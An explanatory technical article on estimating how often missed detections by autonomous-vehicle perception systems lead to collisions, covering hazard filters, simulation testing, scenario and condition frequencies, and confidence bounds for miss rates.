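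These figures depend on where the distance starts and ends. Kaul and colleagues measure to the centre of the object. If the measurement also starts at the vehicle's centre, two cars that are each 4.5 m long touch when the measured distance is still 4.5 m. The vehicle in the 20 m example would then need to brake at 5.1 m/s² instead of 3.7 m/s², which would change the miss from moderate to critical.

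A missed object's score is the highest value from any frame in which the system missed it. One missed frame at 15 m therefore counts as much as forty such frames, whereas the stopped-car pattern requires at least 14 misses.

A more serious problem is that the formula uses the recorded speed, and the driver had already slowed down for the object. Suppose a human driver made the stopped-car approach described earlier, braking comfortably at 2.01 m/s² from 34.7 m away, and a detector run on the recording missed the car in all 55 frames. The required braking would peak at 1.97 m/s², so the miss would count as safe. A vehicle that relied on this detector would have driven into the stopped car without braking.

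The vehicle could also steer around the object, so Kaul and colleagues calculate a second score, the sideways acceleration needed to avoid it. Passing a car straight ahead takes a shift of 2.3 m, including a margin of half a metre. Doing that in two seconds requires 1.15 m/s², slightly more than a comfortable lane change. By this score, 98 to 99 percent of all errors were safe. Most of them involved objects so far to the side that the vehicle hardly needed to steer.

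### How the filter changes the hazardous share

Kaul and colleagues tested two lidar systems, AB3DMOT and CenterPoint, and one that combines lidar with cameras, BEVFusion. They grouped the misses by object, so a car missed in 30 frames counts once. On the nuScenes validation set, the three systems missed a total of 12,656 cars and trucks, where an object that two systems missed counts twice. The set has 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each, or about 50 minutes of driving, so the count can be converted to an hourly rate.

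| | Reachable-set filter | Box-overlap filter |
|---|---|---|
| Missed objects kept by the filter | 12,446 (98%) | 303 (2%) |
| Critical or imminent | 2,946 | 47 |
| Share of all missed objects | 23% | 0.4% |
| Per system and hour of driving | about 1,180 | about 19 |

Both columns use the same detectors, recordings and braking threshold, but the number of hazardous misses differs by a factor of 63. Nearly all of this difference comes from the filter rather than the braking score, because a similar share of the objects each filter kept were critical (24 and 16 percent).

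Most of the additional misses look harmless. Kaul and colleagues found that about 90 percent of the missed cars that the reachable-set filter classed as critical never came within 1.75 m of the vehicle's path, measured sideways. Half of the critical cars were more than 20 m to the side. Excluding the cars that stayed off the path would leave about 240 of the 10,671 missed cars, or 2 percent. This third figure isn't reliable either, because a car about to pull out is also off the path until it moves.

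A "hazardous miss rate" calculated this way therefore means little unless the analyst also states the filter. The lower figure is not clearly better. If all 19 critical misses per hour led to collisions, the vehicle would crash about every three minutes, so even the strict filter may still count many misses that would not cause a collision. The strict filter also discards objects that could become dangerous by changing course.

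A filter used in a safety argument, like a miss pattern, may keep harmless misses but must not discard dangerous ones. The reachable-set filter nearly meets this requirement, but the braking score applied after it does not, as the 55-frame example shows. These recordings may therefore contain more than 2,946 hazardous misses.

Kaul and colleagues argue that comparisons between systems remain informative because all three went through the same filter. They add up the peak braking for every missed car, which gives 7,550 m/s² for AB3DMOT, 8,247 for CenterPoint and 9,766 for BEVFusion on nuScenes. On Argoverse 2, however, AB3DMOT had the highest total and CenterPoint the lowest. If most of the critical cars are off the path, these totals may reflect parked and oncoming traffic more than danger. The strict filter leaves only about 16 critical misses per system, too few to rank them.

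Kaul and colleagues also report that measuring required braking identifies misses that measuring time to collision does not. Of 3,237 missed objects that required braking harder than 3 m/s², 42 percent never had a time to collision below two seconds. This may partly be another effect of the filter. The rank correlation between their score and an older braking measure that assumes the object keeps a constant speed was only 0.30 under the reachable-set filter, but 0.68 under the box-overlap filter.

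They recommend using the scores to pick out misses that deserve a closer look, not to certify safety. As next steps, they propose a filter based on a lane map, and labels from human reviewers or closed-loop tests to determine which of the selected misses were dangerous.

### Whether the planner would have acted differently

A planner already has much of the information these filters lack, such as the intended route and the lanes. Testers can run it twice on the same frame, once with the true objects and once with the detector's output. If the planned path is the same, the miss had no effect at that moment. In 2020, Philion and colleagues introduced PKL, a score that measures how much a learned planner's two outputs differ.

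Pham Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, measured how often a change in detections matters to a simple braking controller. They ran the same camera-based detector at low and high image resolution, and the high-resolution run found objects the other had missed. The controller uses only objects in a 2.4 m wide corridor, calculates the braking needed to stop 2 m behind the most urgent one, and chooses between keeping speed, slowing down and braking hard. They scored each choice against the true scene, with penalties for braking too little, braking unnecessarily and changing commands. The higher resolution changed the score in only 273 of 3,376 nuScenes frames, or 8 percent.

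Finding more objects did not always help. Across several datasets and planners, between 34 and 62 percent of the changes that affected the score made it worse. In one frame, the low-resolution run missed a bus beside the vehicle's path. The high-resolution run found the bus but placed it in the path, and the controller braked hard unnecessarily, which was a worse outcome than missing the bus.

The result also depends on the planner. The change in resolution affected the PDM-Closed planner in 45 of 1,440 recorded situations from another dataset, nuPlan, and the simpler IDM planner in 5. A list of hazardous misses made with one planner is therefore not valid for a vehicle that uses another.

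Planner-based scores also have weaknesses. PKL measures a difference between plans, and a different plan isn't necessarily dangerous. Passing an obstacle on the left instead of the right changes the path a lot but may be equally safe. The planner can also be wrong. If it tends to ignore pedestrians at the kerb, missing them doesn't change its output, so the score counts those misses as harmless. Pham Cong and Luong note that they evaluate a single decision with the scene and its history held fixed, so their method doesn't show what happens when a miss continues. They say that linking their scores to closed-loop driving remains an open problem.

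In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) installed 16 detectors in a complete driving system and compared each detector's scores on recorded data with how well the system drove in a simulator when using it. The general-purpose nuScenes detection score tracked driving performance better than average precision, the most common measure of detector accuracy, did. They advise against relying on planner-based scores alone. A score that includes more of the driving system does not necessarily predict better how the vehicle will drive.

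### Putting the miss into a simulation

In a closed-loop test, the vehicle reacts to the detector's output, and its reaction changes what happens next. A miss is hazardous if a collision follows. Testers usually skip the sensors and the detector. Instead, they delete some objects from the simulator's list of true objects and pass the rest to the planner.

In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) tested the Apollo driving software by randomly removing the car ahead from its list of objects. The vehicle caught up with that car, which was travelling at 7, 10 or 15 m/s, and followed it to a red light. They separately varied the share of time the car was visible and the average length of the gaps, with at least 30 runs for each setting. Once the car was visible more than about 75 percent of the time, the length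 of the gaps mattered more than the exact share. Two detectors with the same recall can therefore differ greatly in how safely the vehicle drives.

Short gaps in perception can be dangerous. In the highway runs by Ganiuly and colleagues, the collision rate was 27.3 percent after gaps of more than 0.4 seconds and zero when perception worked normally. In stop-and-go traffic, collisions were rarer, but the vehicle came within a metre of another object in 34.6 percent of runs, up from 2.3 percent.

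Ganiuly and colleagues then added a rule that slowed the vehicle whenever its detections became unstable. The highway collision rate fell to 9.4 percent, about a third of its previous level, with no change to the detector, while travel time rose by 6.8 percent. These figures are hard to transfer to another vehicle because the study omits the speeds and the simulator's name, and its two controllers follow very simple rules. It also groups all gaps longer than 0.4 seconds together, so 0.4 seconds is not a measured safety threshold.

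*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* examines a vehicle crossing an intersection without traffic lights, comparing 8,695 normal runs with 9,661 runs that each contained one of six types of perception error. Missed detections raised the odds of a collision the most, to 5.2 times the normal odds of roughly 1 in 100. The effect of an error depended on which crossing car it involved. Taken together, missed and phantom detections raised the odds about sixfold when they involved the first car and fivefold for the second, but lowered them to a quarter of normal for the third. The researchers attribute this to the timing of traffic in their scenario and expect other speeds or starting positions to change the result.

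The study also shows that near misses can be a misleading substitute for collisions. Missed detections ranked first of the six error types by collisions but fifth by how much they reduced the smallest distance to another car, so a tester who measured only distances would have considered them one of the milder errors.

Testers use such substitutes because collisions are rare even in simulation. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) compares several perception systems that control the brakes of a simulated vehicle, with 465 runs for each. Preventable collisions occurred in 2 to 8 of each system's runs. If the runs were independent, even the difference between 2 and 8 could arise by chance about one time in nine. The study therefore also counts situations in which the vehicle should have braked and did not. These are more frequent, but not all of them end in a crash.

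Another drawback of deleting objects from a list is that the tester has to decide when they disappear. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) reduce this problem by simulating errors with a statistical model of a detector's real errors on nuScenes, separately for camera, lidar and a combination of both. The simulation is then only as realistic as that model.

Testers can avoid modelling the errors by running the real detector on simulated sensor data, but the results then depend on the quality of the images. In *RECAST* (2026), the same camera-based planner drove through the same reconstructed street scenes with two methods of drawing the other cars. It avoided a collision in 22.2 percent of runs with one method and 63.0 percent with the other. The drawing, rather than the planner, probably caused many of the collisions with the first method.

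Recordings thus contain real misses but no reaction to them, while simulations contain a reaction but usually artificial misses. Testers could combine the two by rebuilding each recorded scene in a simulator and deleting only the objects that the detector missed, in the frames where it missed them. The choice of filter would matter much less, because a loose filter would only add computing time. The simulated approaches by Czarnecki and Kuwajima averaged 54 seconds. At that speed, one run for each of the 2,946 critical misses would take less than two days. Simulating all 12,656 misses would take about eight days and would make the filter and the braking threshold unnecessary. Most of the work would be in rebuilding the scenes, because someone would have to decide how other road users would have responded to a vehicle that did not brake.

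## How do operating conditions and their frequencies enter the rate?

Estimating a collision rate requires knowing which misses are hazardous, as well as the frequencies of the scenarios and of operating conditions such as rain, glare and crowding. The analyst has to find these frequencies outside the detector test.

### The rate as a sum of products

For each scenario, Salay and colleagues multiply the exposure, the pattern rate and the probability of a collision given the pattern. Their scenarios do not overlap, so the products simply add up:

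collision rate = sum over scenarios of [exposure × pattern rate × P(collision | scenario and pattern)] + allowance for other scenarios

The unit comes from the exposure. If exposure is the number of scenarios per kilometre, the result is collisions per kilometre.

The pattern rate is hard to measure directly, because a reasonably good detector produces the pattern so rarely that a test may contain no example. Misses are much more common under some conditions than others, however, so Salay and colleagues split the pattern rate:

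pattern rate = sum over conditions of [P(condition | scenario) × P(pattern | scenario and condition)]

This is the law of total probability. It is exact if the conditions never overlap and together cover every run of the scenario. To cover every run, Salay and colleagues include a nominal condition, which holds whenever none of the listed conditions does. Rain and glare can coincide, so to avoid overlap the analyst has to treat rain alone, glare alone and both together as three conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, and each needs its own frequency and test data.

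The conditions in this second sum should affect only the detector's output. Rain also makes the road slippery, which lengthens the braking distance, so a collision becomes possible after fewer misses. The analyst therefore needs a separate wet-road scenario with its own miss pattern.

### Choosing the conditions

ISO 21448 leaves developers to decide how to find triggering conditions. Czarnecki and Kuwajima explain that the triggering condition for a miss combines the object itself with something that makes it hard to detect, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance.

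Salay and colleagues suggest finding such conditions with a hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), which safety engineers developed for industrial plants. Engineers apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each step of a process to find out what could go wrong. *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) applies this to computer vision. For instance, "more" light than expected leads to glare. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that nine experts worked on the analysis for a year and produced a public checklist of more than 900 hazards.

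The checklist does pick out difficult images. Zendel and colleagues marked the listed hazards in two public datasets, one of them KITTI, which was recorded in Karlsruhe, Germany. They ran six algorithms that estimate depth from a pair of cameras, and together the six did clearly worse at the hazards than on average. A follow-up, *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel and colleagues, 2017), found the same link with nine algorithms and five datasets, and listed cases that none of the datasets contained. Neither study tested object detectors or lidar.

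A list can also start from the physics of each sensor. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (2026) does this for radar, lidar and cameras. Its lidar disturbances include weak returns from the object, noise, and reflections from raindrops, and its camera disturbances include partly hidden objects, low contrast and overexposure.

A list of possible factors does not show how much each one matters. Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, write that existing work lacked a systematic way to quantify these factors. They model the links between conditions and lidar errors as a Bayesian network, a diagram of which factors influence which others, with a probability for each link. The network can represent conditions that tend to occur together without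 a separate test for every combination, but only if the assumed links are right.

For the stopped car, Salay and colleagues used one condition besides the nominal one: a crowded scene, defined as more than ten objects within 40 m. They chose it because they expected more misses in crowded scenes.

### From a frame miss rate to a pattern rate

The test gives a frame miss rate for each condition, whereas the sum needs the probability of at least 14 misses in an approach of 55 frames. If p is the frame miss rate and misses in different frames are independent, the binomial distribution supplies the link:

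P(at least 14 misses) = sum from k = 14 to 55 of C(55, k) × p<sup>k</sup> × (1 − p)<sup>55 − k</sup>

p<sup>k</sup> × (1 − p)<sup>55 − k</sup> is the probability of one particular arrangement of k misses, and C(55, k) is the number of such arrangements. Salay and colleagues print one version of the sum from k = 1, which would give the probability of any miss (98 percent at p = 0.067), but their results match the sum from k = 14. Approaches that begin below the speed limit take fewer than 55 frames, which makes 14 misses less likely, so the formula gives an upper bound for them. Independence between frames is a strong assumption, because a car that is hard to detect in one frame is usually hard to detect in the next.

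The pattern rate is highly sensitive to the frame miss rate p. When p rises by a factor of 1.6, from 0.067 to 0.110, the pattern rate rises by a factor of about 180, from 1.15 × 10<sup>−5</sup> to 2.06 × 10<sup>−3</sup>.

The formula also applies the same p to the whole approach, although a lidar receives more returns from a car as it gets closer. This is safe if p is the true average over the approach. For example, if all the misses fell in the first 28 frames, at a rate of 13.2 percent, and none in the last 27, the average would still be 6.7 percent, but the pattern rate would fall to about 3 × 10<sup>−6</sup>.

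In *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023), a collision instead requires the detector to miss the object in all *m* frames before it is too late to react, which has probability p<sup>m</sup>. In the stopped-car example, the vehicle travels 13 metres, or 11 full frames, between the point where it should start braking and the point where even full braking is too late. At p = 0.067, the formula gives about 10<sup>−13</sup>, roughly a hundred million times less than the binomial sum. The formula applies only if a single detection is enough to prevent the collision. That may be true of an emergency brake that stays on once triggered, but not of a vehicle that releases the brakes when its tracker loses the car.

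### The stopped-car total

Salay and colleagues tested PointPillars, a lidar detector published in 2019, on KITTI frames with a car ahead. They added a 99 percent confidence margin for sampling error to each measured share.

| | Nominal scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured frame miss rate | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Frame miss rate with margin | 0.067 | 0.110 |
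| Pattern rate | 1.15 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 2.06 × 10<sup>−3</sup> |
| Share of scenes, with margin | 0.973 | 0.043 |
| Contribution to the total | 1.12 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 8.86 × 10<sup>−5</sup> |

The two contributions add up to 9.98 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, or about one hazardous pattern in 10,000 approaches. The shares add up to slightly more than 1 because both include a conservative margin.

Salay and colleagues assume that every pattern leads to a collision and that the vehicle meets a stopped car at every intersection, with 500 m between intersections. Ten thousand approaches then take 5,000 km, so the estimate allows one collision per roughly 5,000 km, or one per 125 hours at 40 km/h. They publish the figure as 2.20 × 10<sup>−7</sup> per frame, which looks much more reassuring because the vehicle covers only 1.11 m in a frame.

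The figure is an upper limit under the stated assumptions, and the true rate may be far lower. If the vehicle met a stopped car at only one intersection in ten, the same pattern rate would allow one collision per 50,000 km.

Crowded scenes account for 89 percent of the total, yet the detector missed slightly fewer cars in them than in nominal scenes. Their share is large because there are only 67 crowded test frames. With so few, the margin more than doubles the measured miss rate, and the binomial sum magnifies the difference. Collecting more crowded frames is therefore the easiest way to lower the estimate, and the large share doesn't show that crowding is dangerous.

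None of these numbers describes the detectors on today's vehicles. The KITTI data come from clear summer days in one small city, and the example uses a single lidar. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) used the same detector design in *MTBF Model for AVs*. They call theirs an academic version chosen to illustrate the method, and expect a real vehicle with several cameras, lidars and radars to do significantly better.

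### Where the frequencies come from

Salay and colleagues suggest weather bureaus as a source for the frequency of rain, poor visibility and low sun, and sales statistics for the colours and shapes of vehicles. They note that these figures may vary with the region in which the vehicle will operate. They ask for a lower limit on each frequency as well as an upper one, because the share of nominal runs is calculated by subtracting the share of the listed conditions from the total.

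These sources don't directly measure the frequency the formula needs. A weather bureau, for example, can report the share of hours with rain, but the formula needs the share of approaches to a stopped car that take place in rain. The two are equal only if rain and the scenario are independent. Salay and colleagues consider independence a reasonable assumption for lighting and crossing an intersection, but not for heavy rain and a slippery road.

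The published example uses the share of crowded scenes in the whole test set, which was 3.5 percent. Among the 1,546 frames with a car ahead, 67 were crowded, or 4.3 percent. A higher share is expected because places where a vehicle has a car in front of it tend to be busy. The published limit, 3.5 percent plus a margin of 0.8 points, is also 4.3 percent, so it leaves no margin above the share for frames with a car ahead. Using 4.3 percent with its own margin of 1.3 points would raise the total to about 1.3 × 10<sup>−4</sup> per approach, or one collision per 3,900 km.

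ISO 21448 doesn't help analysts avoid this mistake. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) point out that the standard distinguishes exposure, which concerns scenarios in which a hazard can lead to harm, from the "occurrence" of triggering conditions, but never formally defines occurrence. The standard's definition of exposure comes from ISO 26262 and refers to faults. Putze and colleagues propose defining occurrence as the probability of meeting a triggering condition during operation, as a note in the standard describes it. This is still a frequency over all driving, so multiplying it by the exposure is correct only if the condition and the scenario are independent.

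Exposure also depends on how the vehicle drives. Putze and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier study that estimated exposure from experienced human drivers on a prescribed route. An automated vehicle that keeps a longer gap will meet fewer cars braking close ahead, but other drivers may cut in front of it more often.

Developers can use this dependence to reduce risk. *Uncertainty Aware Data Driven Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues, 2022) estimates from field data how often an adverse event occurs and how often perception fails, and uses the confidence limits of both estimates to set a safe driving speed. A vehicle with little data has to drive slowly, and may drive faster as data accumulate and the limits tighten.

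### When the test and the road differ

Testers often record rare conditions on purpose, because a random sample would contain too few examples. The mix of conditions in the test then differs from the mix in service. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, point out that a figure for the whole test set describes only that set's mix. Estimating the rate separately for each condition and weighting it by the condition's frequency in service corrects for the difference. CUBICS, a 2026 method by Herd, Kelly and Trapp, does the same with Bayesian estimates for each situation.

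With the stopped-car pattern rates, the share of crowded approaches has a large effect:

| Share of approaches in crowded scenes | Pattern rate | Distance per collision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.2 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 15,600 km |
| 10% | 2.2 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | 2,300 km |
| 20% | 4.2 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | 1,200 km |
| 50% | 1.0 × 10<sup>−3</sup> | 480 km |
| 100% | 2.1 × 10<sup>−3</sup> | 240 km |

A taxi service in a busy city centre would therefore need its own estimate, even with the same vehicle and detector. The last row is also an upper limit for any mix of the two conditions, because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged. Patel and Jung use this limit. A detector that meets its target in every condition meets it for any mix, so the developer doesn't need to know the frequencies. The drawback in the stopped-car example is that this approach raises the estimated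 risk about twentyfold.

The analyst has to calculate the pattern rate for each condition before averaging. With 96.5 percent nominal and 3.5 percent crowded scenes, averaging the two pattern rates gives 8.3 × 10<sup>−5</sup>. Averaging the frame miss rates first needs only one binomial sum, but the average frame miss rate of 0.0685 gives a pattern rate of 1.5 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, less than a fifth of that. The result is too low because this method spreads the additional misses of the crowded scenes evenly over all approaches, when they actually occur together on a few.

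Reweighting corrects only for the conditions on the list. Within each condition, the test frames still have to resemble the frames seen in service, and a label such as "rain" covers very different situations. Patel and Jung compared clear and rainy daytime scenes in nuScenes, where the rain label comes from a short text description that gives no intensity and doesn't separate falling rain from a wet road. The rainy scenes also differed from the clear ones in location and traffic. Of the cars their detector reported, 33 percent were false or badly placed in clear weather and 42 percent in rain, but it is unclear how much of the increase the rain caused.

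Distance made a larger difference. On KITTI, the same share was 34 percent for the nearer half of the detections and 76 percent for the half beyond about 35 m. These figures are for false detections rather than misses, but a miss rate can vary with distance in the same way. The vehicle in the stopped-car example starts braking at 34.7 m, so the test should exclude frames in which the car ahead is farther away than that. Salay and colleagues did not select frames by distance to match the approach. If the detector misses distant cars more often, their miss rate is too high for this scenario, which errs on the safe side.

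Conditions that nobody has listed are more dangerous. Suppose the detector never recognises one stopped car in 1,000 because of its shape or surface. These cars would add 10<sup>−3</sup> to the pattern rate, ten times the published total, and reduce the distance per collision from 5,000 km to about 450 km. The test would hardly reveal them, because on average they would appear in only one or two of the 1,479 nominal frames and raise the measured miss rate by 0.1 percentage points, which is within the 1.5-point margin for sampling error.

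Such cases go unnoticed in the nominal condition because it includes everything that isn't on the list. Salay and colleagues propose separating its truly ordinary runs from the unusual ones, but someone still has to recognise the unusual ones. The Japanese framework evaluates only events that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and recommends collecting unforeseeable events in service to improve the system. Collecting them is a sensible way to learn, but it gives no figure for the risk before the first collisions or near misses.

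Fleet recordings could show which listed operating conditions a test has neglected. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) proposes labelling each segment of a fleet's logs with one of 21 driving behaviours and the operating conditions, then calculating how much the logs cover. The method, which is still a plan, would identify listed conditions that have no recordings, but not conditions missing from the list.

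### Models that start from traffic data

A second group of models uses recordings of real traffic to measure how often a vehicle is in a situation where a perception error could cause a collision, and then calculates how reliable perception has to be.

Oboril and colleagues, from Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye, estimate the mean time between failures (MTBF), where a failure is a collision. They use HighD, 150 hours of drone recordings of German motorways. They count a situation as potentially dangerous if the vehicle ahead is braking, or if it is slower and the time to collision is less than five seconds.

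| Speed | Share of driving time | Dangerous share of that time | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% | 7.2% |
| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% | 11.3% |
| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% | 1.4% |

The products add up to 19.9 percent. In the other 80 percent of driving time, no vehicle is close enough or slow enough to hit, so even a severe miss would do no harm. To keep severe collisions to one per 10<sup>6</sup> hours, perception may make at most 10<sup>−6</sup> / 0.199 = 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup> severe errors per hour, which the paper rounds to a requirement of less than 10<sup>−5</sup>. Human drivers on German motorways have about one accident with severe or fatal injuries per 130,000 hours.

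Oboril and colleagues also ran the calculation forwards, from a measured miss rate to a collision rate. Their PointPillars detector produced 17 frames with severe misses in 1.4 hours of recordings, or 12.1 per hour, which implies a collision about every 25 minutes. The 17 frames came from only three events, and counting events instead of frames would lengthen the time between collisions almost sixfold, to 2.3 hours. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats one miss lasting 500 frames the same as 100 misses lasting five frames each, although a tracker would bridge the short ones.

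This largely explains why the two approaches lead to such different requirements. Suppose the stopped-car scenario is allowed to cause one collision per 10<sup>6</sup> hours. At 40 km/h the vehicle makes 80 approaches an hour, so the pattern rate must not exceed 1.25 × 10<sup>−8</sup> per approach. The binomial sum then allows a frame miss rate of 3.8 percent, or one frame in 26. Oboril and colleagues allow one severe miss in 3.6 billion frames, based on their recording rate of five frames a second. The 3.8 percent limit assumes that misses are independent between frames, so it is far too lenient if they come in long runs, while Oboril and colleagues' limit is far too strict if misses are short and scattered.

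Their model also assumes independence, because it multiplies the error rate by the share of dangerous situations as if errors were equally likely in those situations and in others. Dense traffic could make errors more likely, since vehicles hide one another, and then a smaller share of errors would be harmless than the model assumes. The error rate also came from a different dataset, recorded on roads other than motorways, because no public motorway dataset was large enough.

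*Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) adds time to the model. The vehicle moves at random between a normal state and a hazardous one. In the HighD dataset, at 100 to 130 km/h, a new hazard began about 18 seconds after the last one ended and lasted about four seconds. When a hazard begins, the perception system either recognises or overlooks it, and an overlooked hazard can end in an accident, in late detection or with no consequence. If the system overlooks one hazard in 10,000, the probability of an accident within 9,100 hours of driving is almost 2 percent.

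The estimated 2 percent chance of an accident in 9,100 hours depends mostly on the assumed probabilities that an overlooked hazard leads to one. A vehicle meets about 1.5 million hazards in that time and overlooks about 146 of them, so the estimate implies that only about one overlooked hazard in 7,000 ends in an accident. The researchers chose these probabilities because they had no data for them. If every overlooked hazard led to a collision, as in the cautious version of the stopped-car analysis, the vehicle would crash about 146 times over the same period.

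The researchers also report that how long a hazard goes unnoticed has a negligible effect on safety. This result follows from the design of their model, which assigns the same probability of an accident after 0.8 seconds as after 3.2. In the stopped-car example, however, half a second without braking can decide whether the vehicle crashes.

Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, extended the model to roads with intersections. The vehicle is in one of eight states, depending on whether it is at an intersection, whether it is driving faster than 15 m/s (54 km/h), and whether it has to brake. The team counted the changes between states in a private dataset of human driving. In fast driving, the same probability of overlooking a hazard caused serious accidents more often between intersections than at them. This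 may be because vehicles went from driving fast to braking at high speed 2,870 times between intersections, but only twice within one. In slow driving, where the model allows only minor accidents, overlooked hazards had a greater effect at intersections.

The researchers recommend that developers use such results to decide where better perception would help most. The ranking is more trustworthy than the accident probabilities, which again depend on parameters that nobody has measured. When perception overlooks one hazard in 1,000, the 2022 model gives a probability of more than 30 percent for an accident within 9,100 hours. The 2025 model gives 0.1 percent for a serious accident and 0.12 percent for a minor one. The models cover different roads, but they also use different assumed values for the chance that an overlooked hazard ends in an accident, so the gap doesn't show that motorways are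 hundreds of times more dangerous.

The traffic data also have limits. Seven of the 56 possible changes between states never occurred in the 2025 dataset, and four others occurred fewer than five times. Oboril and colleagues found that the distribution of speeds in HighD still shifted considerably with each recording they added, so they do not consider HighD representative of German motorways. Both datasets also record human drivers, and an automated vehicle's exposure may differ from theirs.

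Combining traffic models with miss patterns could address weaknesses in both. Traffic recordings can replace the assumption of a stopped car every 500 m with a count of how often that happens, including how often it coincides with rain or crowding. The braking analysis can replace the guessed collision probability for an overlooked hazard with one that depends on how long the detector misses the vehicle ahead.

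## How far from the truth can a rate from a finite test be?

Every miss rate in the stopped-car calculation comes from a limited number of frames. Only 67 frames of crowded scenes had a car ahead, and the detector missed the car in three of them, a rate of 0.045. Another 67 frames would probably have given a different count, and this variation is called sampling error. If the true frame miss rate were 3 in 67, about 5 percent of 67-frame tests would contain no misses and about 8 percent would contain six or more. Salay and colleagues allowed for sampling error by adding a margin to each measured rate, but their formula makes the margin too small when there are only a few misses. A more reliable formula raises their estimated collision rate about sixteenfold.

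### What a confidence bound says

An upper confidence bound is calculated from test data so that it rarely falls below the true rate. If the test were repeated many times, a 99 percent bound would fall below the true rate in at most 1 percent of the repeats.

The percentage describes the procedure, not the result of one test. A 99 percent bound of 0.15 doesn't mean that the true rate has a 99 percent probability of being below 0.15. Calculating that probability requires a Bayesian method, which starts from an assumption about which rates were plausible before the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that the two kinds of confidence have "radically different meanings", although people commonly base decisions on either.

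A confidence bound accounts only for sampling error. If all the frames come from clear summer days, the bound applies only to clear summer days. If the labels omit pedestrians that returned no laser pulses, the bound does not account for misses of those pedestrians. The formulas below also assume that frames are independent, which is not true of neighbouring frames from one drive.

The stated confidence level can also be ambiguous. A two-sided 99 percent interval normally allows a 0.5 percent chance of error at each end. Only the upper limit matters in a safety argument, and on its own it is a one-sided 99.5 percent bound. Salay and colleagues used two-sided 99 percent intervals, and the limits below come from intervals of the same kind unless stated otherwise.

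### Four formulas for the upper limit

If a test has n frames and x misses, the measured rate is x/n. The number z depends on the confidence level and is 2.576 for a two-sided 99 percent interval.

The simplest formula, known as the Wald or normal-approximation interval, treats the measured rate as if it followed a bell curve:

Wald limit = x/n + z × √[(x/n) × (1 − x/n) / n]

For 3 misses in 67 frames, the standard error is 0.0253 and the margin is 0.065, which gives the published upper limit of 0.110. Salay and colleagues justify using the bell curve by requiring more than 30 frames. When events are rare, however, the number of misses matters more than the number of frames for whether the bell curve is a good approximation.

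The weakness of the Wald formula is that it calculates the margin from the measured rate. A lucky test with too few misses therefore gives a low estimate and a small margin as well. The Wilson interval avoids this by trying out possible true rates. For each one, it calculates how much the measured rate would vary if that were the true rate, and keeps the rate if the measurement lies within z standard deviations of it. The highest rate that it keeps is:

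Wilson limit = [x + z²/2 + z × √(x × (n − x)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

For 3 misses in 67 frames, this gives 0.160.

The Clopper-Pearson interval doesn't use the bell curve. Its upper limit is the rate p at which a test would produce x or fewer misses with a probability of exactly 0.5 percent:

sum from k = 0 to x of C(n, k) × p<sup>k</sup> × (1 − p)<sup>n − k</sup> = 0.005

The limit p has no simple formula, but a spreadsheet can compute it as the 99.5 percent point of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x, where x is the number of misses and n is the number of frames. For 3 misses in 67 frames, the limit is 0.154.

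When events are rare, the Poisson distribution gives almost the same answer and needs no count of frames. The limit m for the expected number of events solves:

sum from k = 0 to x of e<sup>−m</sup> × m<sup>k</sup> / k! = 0.005

For three events, m is 10.98. Dividing by 67 frames gives 0.164, a little more than the exact limit because a miss rate of 15 percent isn't rare. The Poisson limit is most useful for events counted over time or distance, where dividing m by the hours or kilometres driven gives a limit per hour or per kilometre.

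### How often the limits fail

In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated how often each kind of interval contains the true rate. This share is called the coverage, and it should be 95 percent for a 95 percent interval.

The coverage of the Wald interval is erratic. With a true rate of 0.005, the coverage of the 95 percent interval rises slowly with the number of trials, reaches 0.945 at 591 trials, and drops to 0.792 at 592. It drops because the upper limit for a test with exactly one event is about 2.96/n, which falls just below 0.005 at 592 trials. From then on, the interval from any such test falls entirely below the true rate. About 15 percent of tests with 592 trials have exactly one event. The coverage recovers to 0.948 at 953 trials and drops again at 954.

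With 45 or fewer trials, the 99 percent Wald interval falls short of its stated coverage at every true rate. With 20 trials, its coverage averages only 88 percent. The formula fails most often for very good detectors. For any fixed number of trials, the interval's coverage approaches zero as the true rate does, because nearly every test then contains no events and the interval has zero width.

Brown and colleagues also collected the conditions given in 11 popular textbooks for using the Wald interval, such as at least 5 or 10 expected events, and found that meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee adequate coverage. The crowded scenes had only three misses, too few to meet even the threshold of 5.

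By the same calculation, if the true frame miss rate were 0.06, about 8 percent of 67-frame tests would find at most one miss and so give a Wald limit below the true rate. The stated confidence allows this in only 0.5 percent of tests. If the true rate equaled the published limit of 0.110, about 5 percent of tests would find three or fewer misses. The published limit is therefore close to a one-sided 95 percent bound, which is 0.112 by the exact method.

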